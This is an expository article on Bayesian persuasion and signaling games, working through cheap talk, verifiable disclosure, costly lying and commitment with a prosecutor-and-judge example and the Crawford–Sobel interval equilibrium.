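# Bayesian Persuasion and Signaling Games as Models of Deceptive Influence

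## Senders, receivers and beliefs

Bayesian persuasion and signaling games are models from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. In both, one party tries to change what another believes in order to change what the other does. Economists use them to study advertising, lobbying, courts and school grades. Biologists apply signaling games to animal displays such as antlers, and philosophers apply them to the origin of meaning. The models also bear on which choices about what another party learns are honest disclosure and which are deception or manipulation, a distinction that ordinary moral language draws loosely.

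The looseness comes partly from grouping together messages that can mislead in different ways. *Signaling Games*, Sobel's (2007) survey of the field, starts with a doctor's framed degree, a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic and a telephone message from an old friend. The doctor would face heavy penalties for a forged degree, but she doesn't have to hang up every certificate she has. The celebrity was probably paid for the endorsement and may not use the product. The friend can say anything, true or not, with almost no penalty. A wary patient should therefore think about what the doctor left off the wall, while the person who gets the friend's message should consider that it may be untrue.

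In these models, a speaker influences others only through information. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, distinguishes persuasion from changing people's incentives, for instance by payment or threat, and from making an action easier to carry out. A prosecutor who bribes a judge has not persuaded her in this sense. The central puzzle of the subject, according to *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023), is why people would listen to a speaker they know is trying to change their minds. Game theorists have found several answers, which depend on what the speaker wants, what he can say and when he has to decide.

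### The parts of a communication game

The **sender** has or controls the information, and the **receiver** acts on what the sender communicates. The **state** is the fact that the receiver does not know and that matters to her decision. Economists often call it the sender's "type", because in many applications it is a fact about the sender, such as a job applicant's ability. The receiver starts with a **prior**, the probability she assigns to each possible state. She then observes a **message** and revises the prior into a **posterior**.

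A **signaling policy** is a rule that sets the probability of each message in each state. Examples include "always report the truth", "say 'guilty' whatever the facts", and "report the truth nine times in ten". Many philosophers and biologists use "signal" for the single message the receiver observes, whereas economists working on Bayesian persuasion use it for the whole policy.

The moral question depends partly on the difference between a message, which can be true or false, and a policy, which can only be more or less informative. A sender who never says anything false can still tell the receiver very little by staying silent at the right moments.

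### A prosecutor and a judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor, the sender, faces a judge, the receiver, who must convict or acquit a defendant. The state is the defendant's guilt or innocence, and the prosecutor and judge both initially believe that the probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge wants the correct verdict, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

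| | Defendant guilty (probability 0.3) | Defendant innocent (probability 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge convicts | Judge 1, prosecutor 1 | Judge 0, prosecutor 1 |
| Judge acquits | Judge 0, prosecutor 0 | Judge 1, prosecutor 0 |

The prosecutor and the judge want different verdicts only when the defendant is innocent, which is true in 70 percent of cases. The facts hurt the prosecutor in those cases and help him when the defendant is guilty.

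Suppose that after hearing all the evidence, the judge assigns guilt a probability of q. Convicting earns her 1 with probability q, and acquitting earns her 1 with probability 1 − q, so her expected payoffs are q and 1 − q. She therefore does at least as well by convicting when q is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 both verdicts are equally good for her, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. This assumption is less arbitrary than it looks, because a prosecutor who controls the evidence could always remove the tie by aiming for a posterior slightly above 0.5.

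Real criminal courts require much more than even odds to convict. A judge who counted a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal would convict only at a posterior of 0.9 or more. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and the value of 0.5 comes from treating both errors as equally bad for simplicity.

With no information, the judge keeps her prior of 0.3, which is below the threshold, so she acquits everyone. She is right about the 70 percent who are innocent, so her expected payoff is 0.7. The prosecutor gets nothing. If the judge could see the truth, she would always be right and would convict 30 percent of defendants. We can compare any rule of communication with these two benchmarks by how often the judge convicts and how often she is right.

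Little defines a message as persuasive if it leads the receiver to an action that the sender prefers to the one the receiver would have taken without communication. Since this judge acquits by default, a persuasive message is one that gets her to convict. The definition covers both honest and dishonest messages. A true report that a guilty defendant is guilty persuades her, and a false report that an innocent defendant is guilty might too.

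### How a message changes a belief

A rational receiver revises her beliefs by **Bayes's rule**, which is where the "Bayesian" in Bayesian persuasion comes from. For the judge and a message m, the rule is:

P(guilty | m) = P(m | guilty) × P(guilty) ÷ [P(m | guilty) × P(guilty) + P(m | innocent) × P(innocent)]

The numerator is the probability that the defendant is guilty and the message arrives. The denominator is the probability that the message arrives at all.

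Suppose a forensic test returns a match for 80 percent of guilty defendants and 20 percent of innocent ones. Among 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty and 700 are innocent. The test returns a match for 240 of the guilty and 140 of the innocent, a total of 380. The posterior after a match is 240/380, or about 0.63, and the judge convicts. The test returns no match for 60 guilty and 560 innocent defendants, so the posterior after "no match" is 60/620, or about 0.10, and she acquits. She now gives the correct verdict in 800 of the 1,000 cases, up from 700, although she also convicts 140 innocent people whom she would have acquitted without the test.

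A weaker test might not change the verdict. If it reported a match for 60 percent of the guilty and 40 percent of the innocent, the posterior after a match would be 180/460, about 0.39. The judge would be more suspicious than before but would still acquit, because information changes the verdict only when it moves her belief across the threshold.

Two properties of the rule matter for any attempt to influence a rational receiver. First, her beliefs match frequencies. Among all the cases in which the judge holds a posterior of 0.63, about 63 percent of the defendants are guilty. Second, her posteriors average out to her prior. In the first test, a posterior of 0.63 arises 38 percent of the time and a posterior of 0.10 arises 62 percent of the time, for a weighted average of 0.3. As Little explains, if the judge expected the evidence to leave her more convinced of guilt on average, she should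 already have raised her prior.

A message's value as evidence also depends on the sender's policy. A laboratory that reported a match for every defendant would leave the judge's belief at 0.3, even though the word "match" would be the same. To interpret a message, the receiver therefore needs some idea of when the sender would send it, which depends on how the sender expects her to respond.

### Best responses and equilibrium

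A **best response** is a strategy that does at least as well as any other, given the other players' strategies. A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

*Convention for One* (2026), a short philosophical note on habits that people form with their past and future selves, describes a signaling game that is about as small as possible. It has two states, two messages and two acts. The sender sees the state, the receiver sees only the message, and both earn 1 if the act matches the state and 0 if it does not. Suppose the sender uses message a for state 1 and message b for state 2, and the receiver reads them that way. Neither can do better by switching. The opposite code works equally well, as long as both players use it.

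The same game also has a worse equilibrium, called babbling, in which the sender's message does not depend on the state and the receiver ignores it. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because the sender's message has no effect if the receiver ignores it, and she learns nothing by listening if it is uninformative. Players can get stuck in this equilibrium even when their interests are identical.

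Because a receiver acts on beliefs, the usual definition of equilibrium for these games, called perfect Bayesian equilibrium, includes them. Little states it as three conditions. In the court example, the prosecutor's message must be the best one for him in each state, given how the judge responds to messages. The judge's verdict must be the best one for her, given her posterior. And her posterior must come from applying Bayes's rule to the policy the prosecutor actually follows, wherever the rule applies.

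Bayes's rule does not determine the receiver's beliefs after a message that the sender's strategy never produces. If the prosecutor's policy never produces silence, for example, then silence has probability zero and applying the rule would require dividing by zero, so the judge may believe anything if the prosecutor does stay silent. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3* of a graduate course at MIT, says that signaling games often have many equilibria because of this freedom. Economists have proposed several further restrictions on beliefs to reduce the number of equilibria.

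Deception is also harder to define in equilibrium, because the receiver understands the sender's policy. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) studies a sender who almost always exaggerates, and finds that the receiver is not systematically fooled, because she expects the exaggeration and discounts for it. She can still be wrong in a particular case, as the judge is when she convicts an innocent defendant after a match. A definition of deception in these games must therefore either depend on what a particular message does to the receiver's beliefs or assume that she misunderstands the policy.

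### The rules of communication

The models come from different fields. The philosopher David Lewis introduced signaling games in *Convention* (1969) as part of a theory of conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that, on this theory, conventions need no prior agreement, explicit or tacit. People without a language could hardly have met to agree on one. In economics, Michael Spence modeled education as a signal of ability in 1973. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied senders who can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzed a better-informed sender whose messages are free and unchecked. Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 paper turned attention to senders who fix a policy in advance.

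The prosecutor's position when he speaks changes from one rule to another, even when the prior and the payoffs of the court case stay the same.

| Model | When does the sender choose? | Can a message be false? | Does falsehood cost the sender anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | After learning the state | Yes | No |
| Verifiable disclosure | After learning the state | No, but he may withhold | Does not arise |
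| Costly lies | After learning the state | Yes | Yes, and a bigger lie costs more |
| Costly signaling | After learning the state | The message is an action, such as earning a degree, which the wrong sender can imitate | Yes, imitation costs more than the genuine signal |
| Bayesian persuasion | Before learning the state | He must report the result as it comes out, but the policy can produce "guilty" for an innocent defendant | No |
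| Evolved signals | Nobody need choose; selection or learning shapes behavior | Only in a functional sense | Depends on the signal |

Some of these rows describe closely related models. Kartik multiplies the cost of a lie by a number k. When k = 0, the model becomes cheap talk, and as k grows without limit, lying becomes in effect impossible, as verifiable disclosure assumes. Costly signaling differs because an honest sender also bears a cost. In Spence's model, an able worker gets an education that a less able worker would find too costly to copy, and employers infer ability from the degree.

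The players' interests matter as much as the rules, though the table omits them. Lewis's game has the same three features as a court where the prosecutor may say anything: messages are free, unchecked and sent after the sender learns the state. But Lewis's sender and receiver want the same thing, while a prosecutor and judge want different things when the defendant is innocent.

Accounts of Bayesian persuasion differ on how to describe what the sender does. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor chooses an investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness), and the law requires him to report the full outcome. On this description he never lies, and an innocent defendant who gets a "guilty" result is the victim of an imperfect test. Little describes the same mathematics as a sender who commits to a messaging strategy and sometimes lies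 under it, saying the news is good when it is bad. The probabilities and verdicts are the same under both descriptions, so whether the prosecutor has been honest seems to depend on something else, such as what the judge takes "guilty" to mean in the report.

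## Cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and costly lies

Under cheap talk, the prosecutor already knows whether the defendant is guilty and can say anything without being checked or penalized. In the court case, he never gets a conviction this way.

The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts are, so he would never send a message that gave him a lower chance of conviction than another. All the messages he uses must therefore lead to conviction equally often. If that chance were above zero, the judge would have to be willing to convict after every message, which requires a posterior of at least 0.5 each time. But her posteriors average out to her prior of 0.3, so they cannot all be that high. She therefore acquits everyone and is right 70 percent of the time, as she would be if the prosecutor had said nothing.

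Little proves more generally that no message can persuade a rational receiver if the sender cares only about her action and always wants to push it the same way. She may still learn something from the message. A prosecutor who expects an acquittal whatever he says has no reason to avoid the truth, so he might say "guilty" slightly more often when the defendant is guilty than when the defendant is innocent, and the judge's posterior probability of guilt after hearing it might rise to 0.4. It cannot rise above 0.5, because the judge would then convict whenever she heard "guilty", and the prosecutor would start saying it about every defendant.

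Unchecked talk works better when the two parties share some interests. Suppose the prosecutor puts weight w on getting a conviction and weight 1 − w on the verdict being correct. When the defendant is innocent, he gets 1 − w from telling the truth and w from a successful lie. He therefore tells the truth as long as w is at most one half, the threshold Little finds in a similar model. The judge can believe this prosecutor without proof if she knows that he cares at least as much about a correct verdict as about a conviction.

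### A sender with a moderate bias

Many advisers want almost the same thing as the receiver. A financial adviser who earns commission might want a client to invest somewhat more than is best for her, though not everything she owns. Crawford and Sobel built their model for such senders. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most widely used version of the model and turns it into a test for language models.

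The state ω is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees the state and sends a free, unverifiable message. The receiver then chooses an action a, also between 0 and 1. The receiver's loss is (a − ω)², so she wants her action to match the state. The sender's loss is (a − ω − b)², so he wants the action to exceed the state by b, his bias. If the receiver knows only that the state lies in some interval, her best action is the midpoint.

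Full honesty is not an equilibrium. If the receiver believed every report, a sender with a bias of 0.12 who saw a state of 0.5 would report 0.62 and get the action he wanted. Vaguer messages can still be part of an equilibrium. Suppose the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the state, with boundaries 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1. The receiver then chooses the midpoint of the reported interval as the action.

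For this to be an equilibrium, a sender whose state falls exactly on a boundary t_j must be indifferent between the action for the interval below and the action for the interval above. If he strictly preferred the upper one, so would senders slightly below the boundary, and they would claim to be above it. His ideal action is t_j + b, and because losses depend on squared distance, he is indifferent only if this ideal lies halfway between the two midpoints:

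t_j + b = ½ × [(t_{j−1} + t_j)/2 + (t_j + t_{j+1})/2]

Multiplying both sides by 4 and collecting terms gives:

(t_{j+1} − t_j) = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b

Each interval is therefore longer than the one before it by 4b. If the first has length ℓ, the lengths are ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on, and all N of them must add up to 1:

Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1

The first interval must have positive length, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest possible number of intervals is therefore the smallest whole number that is at least −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b).

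If b = 0.12, the sender can convey at most two intervals, because 2bN(N − 1) must be below 1 and is 0.48 for two intervals but 1.44 for three. The first interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, so the sender in effect says either "low", meaning 0 to 0.26, or "high", meaning 0.26 to 1. The receiver responds with 0.13 or 0.63. A sender at the boundary wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both actions. A sender who sees 0.2 wants 0.32 and does better with 0.13, while one who sees 0.3 wants 0.42 and does better with 0.63, so neither gains by switching messages.

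The low interval is shorter because a sender who wants to push the action up has little reason to understate. The receiver can therefore interpret a low claim more precisely than a high one, which many different senders would like to make. With a much smaller bias of 0.01, seven intervals are possible, and their lengths grow from about 0.02 at the bottom to about 0.26 at the top. With a bias of 0.25 or more, only one interval is possible, so the receiver learns nothing.

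Crawford and Sobel proved under much broader assumptions that communication takes this form, with the sender reporting only which interval the state lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist. They gave a counterexample to those statements and corrected the proof, so the theorem still holds.

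Both players lose from the vagueness. At b = 0.12, the receiver's average loss is 0.083 if she learns nothing, 0.035 with two intervals and zero if she learns the state. The sender's average loss is higher than hers by b², or 0.014, in each case, so he too would do best on average if she always learned the state. Before he sees the state, he would promise to report it honestly, but once he has seen it he would rather exaggerate, and the receiver knows this.

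In this example the receiver would do even better by letting the sender decide. He would always overshoot by 0.12, but her loss would be only 0.014, less than half of what she loses by listening and deciding for herself. Kartik reports a result by the economist Wouter Dessein that in this version of the model, delegation beats cheap talk whenever cheap talk could convey any information. Delegation would not help in the court case, because a prosecutor with the power to decide would convict everyone, and the verdict would be right only 30 percent of the time.

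### Babbling and expected exaggeration

A small bias makes useful communication possible but does not guarantee it, because babbling is an equilibrium of every cheap-talk game. In the babbling equilibrium at b = 0.12, the receiver always chooses 0.5, and both players do worse on average than with two intervals. Economists often set babbling aside when a more informative equilibrium exists, but this is a judgment about what sensible players would do, and the definition of equilibrium does not require it.

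The choice of words is also arbitrary. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) shows that if you swap the messages in any cheap-talk equilibrium and let the receiver reinterpret them to match, you get another equilibrium with the same actions in every state. The sender in the example could announce the upper interval by saying "above 0.26", "0.63" or "1". Only some of these statements are literally true, but the receiver chooses 0.63 in each case because she responds to what senders who use the phrase have usually seen.

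The receiver discounts any exaggeration she expects. If a sender always adds his bias of 0.12 to the true figure, she subtracts 0.12 and he gains nothing. He is then tempted to add 0.24, but once she expects that, she subtracts 0.24, and the escalation continues without a natural stopping point. A sender who sees 0.95 also has no room on the scale to add even 0.12. Cheap talk therefore has no equilibrium in which the sender exaggerates by a moderate amount that the receiver can decode, and his equilibrium message reveals only which interval contains the true figure.

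### When the sender cannot lie

Under verifiable disclosure, the prosecutor can either prove whether the defendant is guilty or say nothing. The judge then reaches the correct verdict every time.

A prosecutor whose defendant is guilty can prove it, so he always obtains a conviction. If the judge also convicted after silence, prosecutors would stay silent about every innocent defendant, and her posterior probability of guilt after silence could be at most 0.3. She therefore acquits after silence. Prosecutors with proof of guilt present it, so the judge can conclude that a silent prosecutor's defendant is innocent. She convicts 30 percent of defendants, all of them guilty.

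With more than two states, the argument takes more steps. In Little's example, the state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the sender wants to look as good as possible, and the receiver's action equals her estimate of the state. Suppose that only senders above 0.5 reveal their number. The receiver then estimates that a silent sender is at 0.25, the midpoint between 0 and 0.5. But a sender at 0.4 would rather reveal that number than be taken for 0.25, and so would everyone else above 0.25. Once they all reveal their numbers, her estimate for a silent sender falls to 0.125, and the senders above 0.125 reveal theirs too. This process, which economists call **unraveling**, continues until only the very worst sender has nothing to gain by revealing the number.

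Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman who has several facts about a product and may report or conceal any of them, but may not misreport. Product demonstrations or laws against false advertising could prevent misreporting. Milgrom also allows vague but true reports, such as "meets or exceeds the standard". The proof, which Milgrom credits in essence to Sanford Grossman, is direct. The salesman can always reveal everything, so whatever he reports in equilibrium must leave the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as the full facts would justify. A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either.

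The buyer protects herself through what Milgrom calls extreme skepticism, assuming that anything the salesman leaves out is as bad as it could be. If he says the product meets or exceeds a standard, she concludes that it just meets it. Verifiability also makes babbling, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore reports nothing useful, much less plausible. She would have to disregard a precise and provable fact about the product, and Milgrom rules this out by requiring her to act in her own interest after every report.

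Verifiable disclosure makes a strong assumption about what the sender can say and a much weaker one about his character. The prosecutor in this model is as eager to convict the innocent as he was under cheap talk, but he has no statement available that would secure that conviction.

### When silence still pays

The unraveling argument depends on the receiver knowing that the sender has information to disclose. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can, in effect, check the statement "I have reported everything I know," but actual buyers often can't. A seller who says nothing about a test may have run it and disliked the result, or he may have no result to report.

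*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* uses the example of a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces good results and withholds bad ones, and the buyer cannot tell whether a silent seller got a bad result or an inconclusive one. Some information always stays hidden in equilibrium.

Suppose the sender in Little's example knows his number three times out of four and otherwise knows nothing. In equilibrium he reveals any number above one third and hides the rest. Half of all senders are then silent. Half of these are ignorant, and their numbers average one half. The other half are hiding numbers that average one sixth. The receiver's estimate after silence is therefore one third, so a sender with exactly that number doesn't mind whether he speaks. Hiding bad news raises the receiver's estimate for the worst senders from an average of one sixth to one third. It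 also lowers the estimate for ignorant senders from one half to one third, although they could not avoid being silent.

In the court case, the prosecutor gains nothing from the same uncertainty. If he has proof of the truth in 80 percent of cases, he presents proof of guilt against 24 of every 100 defendants. When he is silent, the judge's posterior probability of guilt is about 0.08, and she acquits. Of every 100 defendants, six are guilty but go free for lack of proof, and no innocent defendant is convicted. Concealing evidence would help the prosecutor only if the judge might convict after his silence, but she acquits when in doubt.

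Disclosure may also cost money, such as when a seller must pay for an audit or a certificate. If revealing the number in Little's example costs 0.1, senders with numbers below 0.2 stay silent. The receiver's estimate after silence is then 0.1, which is also what a sender at 0.2 would have left after paying to disclose. Silence is still bad news, but it now includes senders with somewhat higher numbers who would gain less from disclosure than it costs. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses anything. In the court case, by contrast, a prosecutor who values a conviction at 1 will pay any amount below 1 to prove guilt, so a cost in that range leaves the verdicts unchanged.

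Finally, receivers may not notice what is missing. Suppose that a quarter of the receivers in Little's example draw no inference from silence and assume an average sender, at 0.5, while the others draw the right conclusion. The sender now hides everything below 0.2. Three quarters of receivers put silent senders at 0.1 and the rest put them at 0.5, so the average response to silence is 0.2. The sender has told no lies and the attentive receivers are not fooled, but their skepticism is not enough to make him disclose what the others miss.

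Limited attention can put a receiver at a disadvantage even when she understands the situation perfectly. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a fixed number of facts, fewer than the salesman has. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favorable facts, up to that limit. The buyer knows this and assumes that each omitted fact is no better than the worst one she heard. Her beliefs are not biased, but she decides with less information than the salesman could have given her, and he chose which facts she heard.

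### Lies at a price

Real senders usually fall between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. They can lie, but they may risk a fine, spend time falsifying accounts or dislike lying. In Kartik's version of Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender reports a number, and his payoff falls by k times the square of the gap between his report and the truth.

Solving Kartik's equations for a bias of 0.25, at which cheap talk conveys nothing, and k = 1 shows that the sender reports about 0.74 when the state is 0.5. The receiver knows how much senders exaggerate, so she correctly infers 0.5 and acts on it. If the sender had reported 0.5, she would have inferred a state of 0.28, because that is the state in which senders normally report 0.5. He therefore tells a lie that deceives nobody and lowers his payoff, because telling the truth would lower it even more.

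The pattern does not hold near the top of the scale. A sender at 0.66 already reports 0.90, which leaves too little room for every higher sender to make a separate report. All senders above about 0.66 therefore claim to be at 1, and the receiver responds with 0.83, the midpoint of their interval. Kartik shows that some bunching at the top occurs for any finite cost of lying, though the bunch shrinks as the cost grows. Some information gets through whenever the bias is below k + 0.25, so even a small cost can make communication possible where cheap talk fails.

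In the court case, the prosecutor can report only "guilty" or "innocent", and a false report lowers his payoff by k. If k is above 1, he loses more by lying than he gains from a conviction, so he tells the truth and the judge believes him. The verdicts are then the same as under verifiable disclosure.

If k is below 1, the prosecutor cannot always be honest in equilibrium, because the judge would believe every "guilty" report and a lie about an innocent defendant would earn the prosecutor 1 − k, which is more than zero. He also cannot lie about every innocent defendant, because the report would then leave the judge at her prior of 0.3, she would acquit, and he would lose k without gaining anything. He must therefore lie about some innocent defendants and not others, which he will do only if lying and honesty give him the same expected payoff.

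Suppose he calls an innocent defendant guilty with probability x. The judge's posterior after "guilty" is:

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7x)

Suppose the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts only if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gains 1 from a conviction and loses k, which is between 0 and 1, if he lies. Let x be the probability that he reports "guilty" when the defendant is innocent. In equilibrium, the probability of guilt after a "guilty" report must be exactly 0.5. If it were higher, the judge would always convict and the prosecutor would always lie, which would lower it to 0.3. If it were lower, she would never convict and he would never lie, which would raise it to 1. Setting 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7x) equal to 0.5 gives x = 3/7. The judge is then indifferent between the two verdicts, and she convicts with probability k after a "guilty" report,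 which makes the prosecutor indifferent between lying and telling the truth. She always acquits after an "innocent" report because it is always true. No other equilibrium exists.

The prosecutor now calls 60 of 100 defendants guilty, though 30 of those 60 are innocent. The judge convicts a share k of the 60. The table shows the results under each rule, with the prosecutor's spending on lies subtracted from his payoff.

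| Rule | Defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted | Judge's payoff | Prosecutor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0.7 | 0 |
| Verifiable disclosure | 30% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Lying cost k between 0 and 1 | 60% × k | 30% × k | 30% × (1 − k) | 0.7 | 0.3 × k |
| Lying cost k above 1 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0.3 |

*All percentages are shares of all defendants.*

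A penalty below 1 does not help the judge. Her payoff stays at 0.7, the same as if the prosecutor had never spoken. Raising the penalty, k, from 0.2 to 0.8 does not reduce lying, and the prosecutor still misreports three in seven innocent defendants. But the judge believes him more often, so wrongful convictions rise from 6 to 24 percent of all cases, while wrongful acquittals fall from 24 to 6 percent. As k approaches 1, the conviction rate approaches 60 percent, the same rate a prosecutor can achieve by committing to a policy in advance. Once k exceeds 1, the prosecutor stops lying and the judge makes no errors.

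These figures are less secure than those for cheap talk and disclosure. The equilibrium requires the judge to convict at exactly the rate k, although she is indifferent and has no reason to prefer that rate to any other. The result also depends on having only two verdicts. In Kartik's model, where the receiver can adjust her action by degrees, a higher cost of lying does make her better informed in the equilibria with a single group of senders bunched at the top.

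The judge's standard of proof affects the prosecutor's honesty more than a moderate penalty does. If she required a posterior of 0.9 before convicting, the same calculation would give x = 1/21, so he would lie about fewer than 5 percent of innocent defendants for any k between 0 and 1.

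## Bayesian persuasion and the power to commit

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender chooses a signaling policy before learning the state and cannot depart from it later. In the court case, this power to commit raises the conviction rate from zero to 60 percent, even though the judge is as rational as under cheap talk and knows that the prosecutor wants convictions.

In Kamenica's description of the game, the sender first picks a policy, which the receiver sees. Chance then determines the state, and the policy generates a message with the probabilities the sender chose for that state. The receiver sees the message, updates by Bayes's rule and acts. The sender makes no decisions after choosing the policy, and the receiver doesn't have to guess the sender's strategy, because the policy determines how strong the evidence from each message is. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the game therefore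 has no babbling equilibria.

### The prosecutor's best policy

A worthless investigation would get the prosecutor no convictions, and a conclusive one would get him 30 percent. His best policy lies between these two:

| | Defendant guilty | Defendant innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a "guilty" report | 1 | 3/7 |
| Probability of an "innocent" report | 0 | 4/7 |

Of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty. All 300 get a "guilty" report, and so do 300 of the 700 innocent defendants. Half of the 600 defendants with that report are guilty, so the judge's posterior probability of guilt is 0.5 and she convicts them all. The other 400 are certainly innocent, and she acquits them. She convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that only 30 percent are guilty.

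No policy can do better, because the judge convicts only when at least half the defendants with the same report are guilty. With 300 guilty defendants, she can convict at most 600. If the prosecutor avoided the tie by aiming for a posterior of 0.51, he would still win convictions in 58.8 percent of cases.

The figure of 3/7 also appeared when lying carried a moderate penalty, but in that case the judge could convict only some of the time after a "guilty" report. A committed prosecutor cannot lie more often than he announced, so the judge can convict after every such report.

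### Which posteriors a sender can produce

Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors **Bayes-plausible** if it averages out to the prior, as a rational receiver's posteriors must. If τ(μ) is the probability that the receiver ends up with posterior μ, and μ₀ is her prior, the condition is:

Σ μ × τ(μ) = μ₀

Because the receiver's posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3, the sender cannot induce a posterior of 0.5 in 70 percent of cases. Those cases alone would contribute 0.35 to the average, and the remaining posteriors cannot be negative to offset the excess.

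Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved the converse: a sender can produce any Bayes-plausible distribution. Their proof constructs the policy. For each posterior μ_s that the sender wants, he assigns a message s and sends it in state ω with probability:

π(s | ω) = μ_s(ω) × τ(μ_s) ÷ μ₀(ω)

The product on the right is the share of all cases in which the state is ω and the message is s. Dividing it by the share of cases in which the state is ω gives the probability of s in that state. For each state, these probabilities sum to 1 across messages because the posteriors average to the prior. Applying Bayes's rule to the policy gives back the posteriors the sender wanted.

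The prosecutor wants a posterior of 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and zero in the rest. Under the formula, he reports "guilty" with probability 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 1 for a guilty defendant and 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7 for an innocent one. Posteriors of 0.9 and 0.2 would require the higher posterior to occur in one case out of seven, so he would send the incriminating message for 3/7 of guilty defendants and 1/49 of innocent ones.

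All this assumes that the sender can learn the truth if he wants to, but few prosecutors can. Kamenica and Gentzkow answer that the state can stand for the result of the best investigation available. If the best test is imperfect, the sender chooses how much of its result to reveal.

### The concave closure

The sender can now search over distributions of posteriors without thinking about individual messages. Let v̂(μ) be his expected payoff when the receiver holds posterior μ and acts on it. In the court case, v̂(μ) is 0 when μ is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

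A policy that produces two posteriors gives the sender a weighted average of two values of v̂. On a graph of v̂, this average lies on the straight line between the two points, directly above the prior. Taking all such averages, including those of three or more points, fills in a region called the convex hull of the graph, written co(v̂). The **concave closure** V is the upper edge of this region:

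V(μ) = sup { z : (μ, z) ∈ co(v̂) }

The concave closure V looks like a string pulled tight over the graph of v̂. Its height at the prior, V(μ₀), is the highest expected payoff the sender can get from any policy, and he gains from persuasion exactly when V(μ₀) is greater than v̂(μ₀).

For the prosecutor, the string runs straight from a payoff of 0 at μ = 0 to a payoff of 1 at μ = 0.5, and is flat from there on. Writing p for the prior probability of guilt:

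V(p) = min(2p, 1)

V(0.3) is therefore 0.6, and the prosecutor should produce the posteriors at the two ends of the sloping segment, zero and 0.5. He could get convictions in 20 percent of cases if the prior were 0.1. With a prior of 0.5 or more, he would want no investigation, since the judge would already convict everyone.

The method used in Bayesian persuasion predates the model. Kamenica recounts that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained a group of game theorists, including Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, from 1966 to 1968. One worry was that American tactics in arms control talks might reveal to the Soviet Union what weapons the United States had. Aumann and Maschler developed the method for repeated games in which one player knows something the other does not, and for decades it stayed within that field.

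The same calculation applies to senders with more public-spirited aims. Kamenica describes a model of speed traps in which the police decide how predictable to make their patrols. Suppose they can cover 20 of 100 miles of road, and drivers obey the limit wherever the chance of meeting a patrol is at least one half. If the police choose miles at random, the chance is 0.2 everywhere and everyone speeds. If they always patrol the same 20 miles, drivers obey on only those 20. But if they announce a zone of 40 miles and patrol a random half of it each day, drivers obey on all 40, as V(0.2) = 0.4 implies.

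### What the judge gains

The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's best policy. She convicts 300 guilty defendants and acquits 400 innocent ones, so she is right in 700 of 1,000 cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing a report. The report only changes her errors from acquitting 300 guilty defendants to convicting 300 innocent ones.

The judge gains nothing from the report because it never makes her strictly prefer a conviction. After "innocent" she acquits, as she would have done without the report. After "guilty" she convicts, but at a posterior of 0.5 an acquittal would have been just as good for her.

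She also cannot lose on average, whatever policy the prosecutor picks. If u(a, ω) is her payoff from action a in state ω, then:

Σ τ(μ) × max_a E_μ[u(a, ω)] ≥ max_a E_μ₀[u(a, ω)]

The left side is her average payoff when she picks the best action for each posterior. The right side is the most she can get without a message. She could always ignore the message and take the same action every time, so responding to it optimally cannot lower her average payoff.

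This guarantee only compares the message with silence. She would have learned more from an honest report of a conclusive investigation, which would have made her right every time. The guarantee also holds only on average, for a receiver who knows the policy and has the right prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if real audiences lose systematically from attempts to persuade them, limited rationality may be the reason. The argument also assumes that the receiver decides alone. In an auction, for instance, a bidder's payoff also depends on what the other bidders have learned and how they respond to it. Nor does the guarantee protect people outside the game. The 300 innocent defendants the judge convicts would have gone free if the prosecutor had said nothing.

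The result that the judge gains nothing depends on how well the prosecutor knows her standard for conviction. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to require a posterior of 0.5 or 0.6. If he aims for 0.5, he can produce the incriminating report in 60 percent of cases, but it has only a half chance of persuading her, so he expects a conviction in 30 percent. If he aims for 0.6, he can produce the report in only 50 percent of cases, but it always persuades her, so he prefers to aim for 0.6. If she in fact requires only 0.5, she now reaches the right verdict 80 percent of the time.

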